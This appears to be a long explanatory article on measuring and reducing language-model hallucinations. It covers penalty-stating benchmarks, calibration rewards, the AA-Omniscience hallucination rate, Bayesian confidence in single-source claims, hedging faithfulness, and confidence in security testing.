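With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% when it chose which questions to answer. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, and this lowered its accuracy.

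### Stating the penalty in the question

Several national exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized errors and explained the marking in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models. They call a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions count, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't.

A model that is told the penalty for errors can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every stated confidence threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and otherwise abstains. Testers can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, which avoids replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

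In February 2026, the researchers used SimpleQA to test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Scoring | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
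|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated, penalty 0 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Not stated, penalty 1 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Stated, penalty 0 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Stated, penalty 1 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The top row shows that the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The next row scores the same answers with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the difference between the two rows is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions and right answers from 71% to 61%.

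When the models were told the scoring, the check helped all four at every penalty. At penalty 0, however, abstaining makes no sense, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from a second attempt at the question, and its fall from 0.71 to 0.61 comes from abstaining.

The check also improved every score at penalty 1 when the question didn't mention the penalty, so penalising errors is enough to make this method attractive. If the penalty is also stated, developers no longer have to choose between high accuracy and few errors, because a single model can adapt to each threshold. When the threshold is hidden, a model that suits a low one will do badly at a high one, and no model can be best at both unless it is always right.

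At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right. The models generally abstained more as this threshold rose, but not enough.

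### Objections to open rubrics

Users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. The *Nature* paper accepts that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect, and suggests that tests with unstated penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. In the case study, at penalty 1, every model without the check scored lower when the question didn't mention the penalty, and Grok 4's score fell from 0.22 to 0.02. This gives some reason for concern that a model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess too much in ordinary conversation.

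No single penalty suits every mistake. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous, especially if it is too high. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They propose using several stated thresholds, which allow objective marking even if the values are arbitrary or random. This makes the test fair to the models, but someone must still choose a threshold for each product.

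Scoring also can't give a model information it lacks. A higher penalty would push Yona and colleagues' simulated model towards discarding half of its right answers. Better incentives can still fix part of the problem, since the four models that scored below zero could have reached zero by abstaining more, even without knowing any better which answers were right. To score well above zero at a high penalty, a model needs enough answers it can reliably identify as right, which depends on discrimination.

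The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out many of the ways people express doubt. "I would guess 12 March" is more useful than "I don't know" and less misleading than a bare date, but a grader must still put it in one of the three categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and regard the categories as a deliberate simplification.

### Rewarding honest confidence in training

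Reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as benchmarks. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, training makes guessing more likely than abstaining. A developer could subtract a fixed penalty L for each error, but if the prompt never mentions the penalty, the model is trained for only one confidence threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and add a Brier term to the reward:

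reward = c − (q − c)²

Here, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. An answer with zero stated confidence earns zero whether it is right or wrong, the same as abstaining.

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For example, if a model gives 12 March a 40% chance of being Mara Ellison's birthday and 3 May a 20% chance, answering "12 March, 40%" has an expected reward of 0.16, and "3 May, 20%" has 0.04. Claiming 90% confidence in 12 March would lose 0.09 on average.

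Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by answering "31 February" to every question with 0% confidence.

The choice of the Brier score also matters, because with it an honest attempt never has a negative expected reward. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1−q) for a wrong one. It also rewards honest confidence in any given answer. But if it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.27, while "31 February" with 0% confidence would get 0. The model would do better by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

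This reward is closely related to open-rubric scoring. Suppose a tester picks the threshold t at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and gives t points for abstaining. A model with confidence q answers whenever q is above t, so it answers with probability q and then earns c. The thresholds above q, at which it abstains, contribute (1−q²)/2 on average. Its expected score is therefore

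qc + (1 − q²)/2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qc − q², which equals Damani and colleagues' reward because c is always 0 or 1. Training with their reward therefore creates the same incentives as training on every threshold at once, provided the model acts on the confidence it states.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward improved it substantially with no loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on types of question that weren't in the training data. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* has a related aim and trains models to abstain when their confidence is too low.

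Like the corrections for obscure subjects described earlier, these methods need verified answers, which are scarce for rare facts. They also reward guessing and abstaining almost equally when the chance of being right is tiny. A random birthday given with an honest confidence of 1/365 has an expected reward of less than 0.00001, compared with 0 for declining to answer, so developers still have to decide whether users should see such a guess. Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold it, particularly from people who ignore warnings about low confidence.

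### What a "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is one of the most prominent tests that penalise errors. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

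The models have no search or other tools, and the instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as right, partially right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The benchmark deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being correct is above 50%. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025.

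The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of a model's answers are false. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a score of 20, so the model got about 37% of all questions wrong (57 minus 20). It failed to give a fully right answer to 43%, so its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%.

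The next table applies the same arithmetic to other models. Where the benchmark's makers give only two of the figures, the others can be calculated from the definitions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
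| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, but more of its answers were wrong than right. GPT-5.5 got fewer questions wrong than GPT-5 but has a higher rate, because the denominator is also smaller. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Someone deciding whether to trust a reply needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. Ignoring partially right answers, this is about 58% for Haiku 4.5, 39% for GPT-5.5 and 13% for Fable 5.2.

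### Where the newest models stand

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in both accuracy and overall score. When the original benchmark launched a year earlier, the best score was 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on it, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis.

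The Carbon and Argon variants of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. They therefore answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. But neither is among the top three by overall score, which all have at least 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 66%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is just behind them with a hallucination rate of 8%. A low rate shows that a model seldom guesses, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

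Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 is the better choice depends on how serious an error is. With the same answers and a penalty of 9 per error, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would stay above zero if its accuracy was above about 26%. This comparison may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which might abstain more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

Penalising errors hasn't led every developer to make models more cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the gain in accuracy and the increase in errors cancelled out, because each was about 1.8 percentage points and the penalty for an error was 1. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would have scored −4 and Fable 5 about −1. Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination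 rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

The benchmark does meet one of Kalai and colleagues' requests, because its results count towards a widely watched ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in the company's main index of model capability. But its questions come from published reference material, so the scores may not reflect how models handle private individuals' birthdays or other facts that appear only once in training.

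Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be hard to compare with these figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the rate for GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. To interpret such a rate, readers need to know the questions, the instructions about guessing and the denominator.

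## How to state confidence in a claim with one source

When only one source makes a claim, the source's overall accuracy isn't enough to judge it by, because some of the source's claims can be much more likely to be true than others. Suppose a clerk enters people's details into a database and gets 95% of the entries right in every field. One field is the person's birthday. Another is a box to tick if the person's home caught fire last year, which happened to one person in a thousand. For Mara Ellison, the private individual invented earlier, the clerk has entered 4 January and ticked the box. The birthday has about a 95% chance of being right, but there is only about a 2% chance that the fire happened.

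### Why the same source deserves different confidence

Suppose a clerk records the birthdays of 365,000 people, spread evenly over the year. A thousand of them were born on 4 January, and the clerk records 950 of these correctly. The clerk gets 18,200 of the other 364,000 birthdays wrong, but these errors are scattered over 364 dates, so about 50 fall on 4 January. Of the roughly 1,000 entries that give 4 January, 950 are right.

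If 1,000 people in a million had a fire, the clerk correctly ticks the box for 950 of them but also ticks it by mistake for 5% of the other 999,000, or 49,950 people. Only 950 of the 50,900 ticks, or 1.9%, are right. A yes-or-no box can be wrong in only one way, so every error about someone without a fire is a false report of one.

Bayes' rule covers both cases:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false)

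For the birthday, the ratio is 0.95 / (0.05/364), or 6,916, which turns odds of 1 to 364 into 19 to 1. For the fire, it is 0.95/0.05, or 19, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 53. What matters is how likely the source would be to make this particular claim if it were false. (Reports of rare software flaws can raise the same problem as the fire.)

The birthday loses its advantage if errors cluster. Suppose half of the clerk's wrong birthdays are 1 January, because the software fills in that date when the clerk skips the field. An entry of 1 January then has only about a 9% chance of being right. Language models also repeat certain errors, such as the popular but wrong birthplaces that Ni and colleagues found, so a popular answer about an obscure person deserves extra suspicion.

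"Right 95% of the time" can also mean that an auditor checked only the ticked boxes and found 95% of them right. In that case, 95% is already the chance that the fire happened, and applying Bayes' rule to it would count the rarity of fires twice.

### When a second report counts

If a second clerk with the same accuracy works independently and also ticks the fire box, the odds rise by another factor of 19, and the probability goes from 2% to 27%. A third independent tick would raise it to 87%. If two independent entries gave the birthday as 4 January, the chance of error would be less than 1 in 100,000.

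If the second clerk copied the first, the second entry adds no evidence. The two entries would match whether or not there was a fire, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the probability stays at 2%. Even a 50% chance of copying removes most of the second entry's value as evidence. The ratio is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 1.86, and the probability rises only to 3.4%.

Forty news sites that carry the same obituary are therefore one source for the birthday in it. Repeated answers from one language model resemble copies too, because they all come from the same parameters. Agreement among them shows what the model has learned, but it doesn't independently confirm the claim. If two databases give the same wrong birthday, they probably have a common origin, because two independent errors would match only about once in 364 cases.

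### What a probability for one claim means

Ellison's date of birth is a fixed fact, so a 95% probability that she was born on 4 January describes how strongly the available evidence supports that date. Someone who has seen her birth certificate can reasonably give a different number.

The 95% comes from treating her entry as a member of a group, called its reference class. But her entry belongs to many groups. Suppose an audit of the whole database found 95% of birthdays right, while a smaller audit of her county found 34 of 40 right, or 85%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The county is the narrower class, but its audit covered only 40 entries, so the 85% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

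A compromise extends the idea behind Laplace's rule of succession, which adds imaginary observations to a record. Counting the database-wide rate as 100 imaginary entries, 95 of them right, gives (95 + 34) / (100 + 40), or 92%. The choice of 100 is a judgement about how much counties differ, and it should be smaller if they differ a lot.

A tester can check the 92% only over many similar claims, as with the probability of any single outcome. For a language model, this reference class might be all its answers about birthdays, or only its answers about private individuals' birthdays where its samples agree to the same degree.

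### Probability and the weight of evidence

Two claims can have the same probability but different amounts of evidence behind them. John Maynard Keynes called this amount the "weight" of the evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

If one clerk got 19 of 20 checked entries right and another got 1,900 of 2,000 right, both were right 95% of the time. One more mistake would lower the first clerk's record to about 90% but leave the second's at about 95%. This difference may matter little if someone has to act at once. If there is time to investigate, it is better to check more of the first clerk's work, because a few more checks could change that estimate substantially. A scoring rule with a fixed confidence threshold does not account for this difference.

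Some institutions therefore report probability and evidence separately. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets rules for intelligence analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which assigns a range of probabilities to each likelihood term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

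| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A 60% chance is "likely" on the US intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale.

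Under the US directive, confidence refers to the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access to the information, its motives and the possibility of deception. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change the estimate.

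Under IPCC guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Readers should not interpret these levels as probabilities. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and they can give a likelihood for a single event only when confidence is high or very high.

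These rules would probably give both Ellison's birthday and the fire "limited evidence" and no likelihood, since each rests on one entry by the same clerk. That label describes the evidence fairly but leaves out the difference between 95% and 2%, so a reader needs both the label and the likelihood.

### Trouble with two scales

US intelligence agencies have tried for decades to express both parts. Marchio writes in *If the Weatherman Can* that a director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. In a 1976 experiment, the agency used percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material, but later dropped the scheme.

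The experiment appears in a critique that the National Intelligence University (NIU) wrote in 2019 and the government released in 2024. NIU found that agencies mostly agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them, and that senior readers were confused. Putting confidence and likelihood in separate sentences didn't end the confusion.

One reason is that the two scales depend on much of the same evidence. NIU calls it nonsensical for an analyst to think that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence in this judgement. If an invasion was unlikely to begin with, only strong evidence could make it almost certain. It is less strange to have low confidence in the judgement that Sylvania almost certainly won't invade tomorrow. An analyst with no inside information could be nearly sure of this because countries seldom invade their neighbours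 on any given day.

The IPCC has had similar difficulties. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that report authors applied the guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Confidence terms had become much more common in earlier reports, and the trend continued in these three.

Even a clear scale helps only readers who know it. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on an IPCC summary that gave no numbers beside its terms, cites research in which readers assigned a wide range of numbers to such terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently when the possible consequences are more serious.

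### How confident wording affects people

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and had them choose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Participants relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

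In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the rate of reliance to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong, strongly worded answer. For GPT-4o, the estimated risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese.

These estimates are rough because they combine two different sets of questions. When GPT-4o used strong wording in English, 89% of its answers were right, so relying on that wording may also be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm. The risk is greater for rare facts, where many more of the strongly worded answers may be wrong. Leaving out confident phrases doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to rely on plain statements, such as a bare "4 January", even more than on strongly worded ones.

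Hedges make people rely less on an answer, but the effect varies by language. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, yet participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging.

### Five ways to express doubt

For Ellison's birthday, a person or a model could reply in several ways.

| Reply | Advantage | Disadvantage |
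|---|---|---|
| "4 January, with 95% confidence" | Precise, and testable over many answers | Means little if the speaker has no track record |
| "Probably 4 January" | Natural and short | Readers attach different numbers to "probably" |
| "In winter" | May be right even if the exact date is wrong | Less useful, and easier to guess |
| "A county database gives 4 January" | Lets the reader check and judge the source | The reader may not know how reliable it is |
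| "I don't know" | Can't mislead anyone about the date | Discards useful evidence |

The replies can be combined. "A county database lists 4 January, about one in twenty of its birthdays is wrong, and I found no other source" gives the reader both the probability of an error and the fact that only one source supports the date. A model recalling a fact from training usually can't name the document it learned from, so it may have to use one of the other replies.

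A speaker who knows something, but not the exact detail, can give a broader answer. Kalai and colleagues did this when they disclosed only that Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, give the example of Mark Bils, a professor born on 1 December 1958. When they asked ChatGPT for his date of birth, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the broader answer "1958" would have been correct.

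One method samples several answers and has a language model write what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. The test used 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers from specific to broad. For example, "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" are all correct birthplaces for the actress Fiona Lewis. When the models answered normally, counting broader answers as correct raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave a specific detail. With this method, the gain was nearly 20 points.

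Ordinary answers from Google's PaLM 2-M were wrong 50% of the time. Letting the model say "I don't know" and using the broader-answer method each reduced this to 35–37%. But the model abstained on about 20% of questions when it could say "I don't know", compared with about 7% under the broader-answer method. The broader-answer method gave correct but broader answers to about 20% of questions.

The method was especially helpful for rare subjects. Accuracy with exact answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, but accuracy with broader answers levelled off. This suggests that models often have some correct information about an obscure person even when they get the details wrong. However, Yona and colleagues point out that broader answers are easier to guess, for instance by assuming that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia. A random guess at the season of a stranger's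 birthday is right about a quarter of the time, compared with 1 in 365 for the date. Some broad answers also give almost no information, such as "a music label" when the question is which label represents a singer.

### Matching the words to the model's uncertainty

A hedge is informative only if the speaker uses it when unsure. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) call a reply faithful if its wording matches the model's internal confidence. They score it as

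faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|

with the average taken over the claims in the reply. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Confidence is the share of newly sampled answers that don't contradict it. If 40% of samples agree on 12 March, the flat statement "She was born on 12 March" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.4. If readers take "possibly 12 March" to mean 50%, that reply scores 0.9.

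Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging the scores evenly across confidence levels, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the Gemini and GPT models they tested never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged when they were confident and sounded certain when they weren't.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *MetaFaith* and found that most matched their wording to their uncertainty poorly. Prompting models to reflect on their own confidence improved this match by up to 61%, while some techniques for improving answer calibration made the match worse. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead fine-tunes a model on its own answers, with hedges added to reflect how often its sampled answers agree.

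In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state a percentage for each sentence. The training rewards percentages that match the model's agreement across samples. It gives extra weight to good answers when the model also predicts how well the two match. Another model then turns the percentages into hedges. The table uses a revised faithfulness score, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. PopQA, the test with many obscure subjects, comes closest to measuring rare facts.

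| Model | PopQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with a *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, with hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, with hedges | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The small models were trained on other PopQA questions, which helps explain their lead on that test, but they did about as well on the other nine tests. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't show how well today's best models do. The results still show that knowing much more doesn't automatically make a model's wording more faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for the trained Qwen model.

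If GPT-5's "perhaps" means 80% confidence on one subject, a user can't safely assume it means the same on another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested how consistently 13 models used such phrases across 11 sets of questions. They calculated a model's average internal confidence when it used each phrase, then used this average to predict its confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points within the same set of questions and 26 points on other sets.

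In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of many hedges and built a tool that converts a hedge into a number. The tool makes a model's wording easier to test, but it can't make "perhaps" reliable if the model uses it inconsistently.

Faithfulness has an advantage over calibration for one-off facts because a tester can check it for each answer without knowing the truth. The tester can ask the same question 20 more times and compare the confidence expressed in the original answer with how much the answers vary. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging also avoids much of the loss from abstaining, because it keeps the right answers and warns the reader about the rest.

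An answer can faithfully reflect a model's internal state and still be false, as when the model confidently states a misprinted birthday it has memorised. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains an unusual name. Its hedges then wouldn't distinguish the birthdays it had learned from those it was guessing.

### Looking the fact up

A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember Mara Ellison's birthday, but its answer then depends on the page it finds. That page may be wrong or about a different Mara Ellison, and ten search results may all be copies of one obituary.

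The model also has to combine the page with what it learned in training. Suppose a page that is right 95% of the time gives 4 January, while the model's own answer is 12 March. The table assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, that it assigns equal probability to all other dates, and that the page and the model's answer have independent origins.

| Model's confidence in 12 March before searching | Chance of 12 March afterwards | Chance of 4 January afterwards |
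|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 92% |
| 99% | 83% | 16% |

How a model should respond to the same page therefore depends on how sure it was before reading it. The model would replace many correct memories with errors if it always trusted the page, and would gain little from searching if it always trusted its memory.

In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues similarly argue that a model with poor estimates of its own knowledge will waste searches on familiar facts or fail to search for unfamiliar ones. They cite studies in which search agents overused their tools, and they criticise tests that score only the final answer, because a successful search can hide those poor estimates. They argue for this approach but don't measure how much it would help with rare facts.

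A simple external rule can partly determine when a model should search. Mallen and colleagues had models retrieve text only for less popular subjects, which improved accuracy and reduced cost. A developer could also require a search for every question about a private individual, or whenever several sampled answers disagree. Such rules can trigger a search without the model expressing doubt, but the model still needs a measure of its own confidence when a page contradicts its memory. If the search finds only the county database, the claim still has one source, and the reply should name that source.

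## Confidence in security claims

People often have to judge security claims on scarce evidence. The claim that a program has a serious flaw may rest on a single report, though one working attack can confirm it. No observation can confirm that no serious flaw remains, since that claim is about flaws nobody has seen.

### Observation can't show that a system is secure

Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a computer system is insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure. Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record neither proves the password safe nor refutes the claim that it is unsafe, since a thief could guess it tomorrow.

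Security advice tends to accumulate because a newly discovered attack can justify another rule about passwords, but no observation can show that an existing rule is unnecessary. A single break-in despite a measure would refute the claim that the measure is enough to keep a system safe. To refute the claim that the measure is necessary, someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

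Even with a mathematical proof, observation can show that a system is insecure but not that a defence is unnecessary, because the proof starts from assumptions about attackers. The proof behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret over a public connection, assumes that a certain calculation is too hard for an attacker. A successful attack would show that this assumption is wrong. Designers may also assume that attackers can do something, such as steal a file of scrambled passwords. If that assumption is wrong, no observation will reveal it, and the designers may keep a defence they don't need.

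Herley's argument applies to claims without a time limit. "Nobody will break into this server before 1 January" can turn out to be false, so a forecaster can give it a probability, and a tester can check the forecaster's calibration over many servers. The check works only if the owners notice break-ins, because undetected ones would make an overconfident forecaster look calibrated.

### Testing as species discovery

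Software testers face a similar problem when their tests find nothing wrong. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Even if it runs for a week without a crash, a flaw may still remain. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats such testing like a survey of animals in a forest. Each test input is an animal, and each distinct program behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code, is a species.

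The Good–Turing estimate then applies, with behaviours seen in only one test as the singletons. If a million tests produce 40 singletons, the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour is about 4 in 100,000. A first crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next test causes one can't be higher than the chance that it shows a new behaviour.

Böhme illustrates the method with a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL that caused no crashes in libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images.

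| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 78% | 98% |

The time since the last new path is a poor substitute for such estimates, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. It was 18 minutes at 12 hours into the run and only 31 seconds at 24 hours, although new paths had become much rarer.

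The last row of the table uses another formula from ecology, which estimates the total number of species:

total paths ≈ paths seen + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, so the estimated total was 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The early estimate was about 18% higher than the later one.

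Böhme points out that these results cover only the inputs the fuzzer could generate from its starting files. They also cover only the kinds of failure the tester's tools can detect. The tool in this run detects memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area, but it would not detect a login page that accepts the wrong password.

### When the tests adapt

Modern fuzzers violate the Good–Turing estimate's assumption of an unchanging source because they use earlier results to generate new inputs. AFL, for example, saves inputs that reach new paths and alters them to create later ones. Böhme calls the resulting distortion adaptive bias.

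Suppose a program rejects every file without a valid header, and a fuzzer's first million random files all fail this check in the same few ways. Then one file gets through. Its behaviour is the only one seen exactly once, so the estimated chance of another new behaviour is one in a million. But the fuzzer now bases half of its inputs on that file, and a fifth of those reach code that no test has reached before. The true chance is therefore 10%, which is 100,000 times the estimate.

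Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, the tests had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later, based on rarely executed statements, was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. Later forecasts were mostly within a percentage point. In a larger trial on six programs, with 8.2 months of total fuzzing time, the estimates became more accurate as the number of tests grew.

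A tester can restore the original assumption by freezing the set of saved files, running a fresh batch of random tests from it, and counting singletons in that batch alone. The estimate then applies to the frozen set and doesn't predict what the fuzzer would find if it started saving new files again.

### The rule of three

If n independent tests all pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. When each test fails with probability p, all n pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

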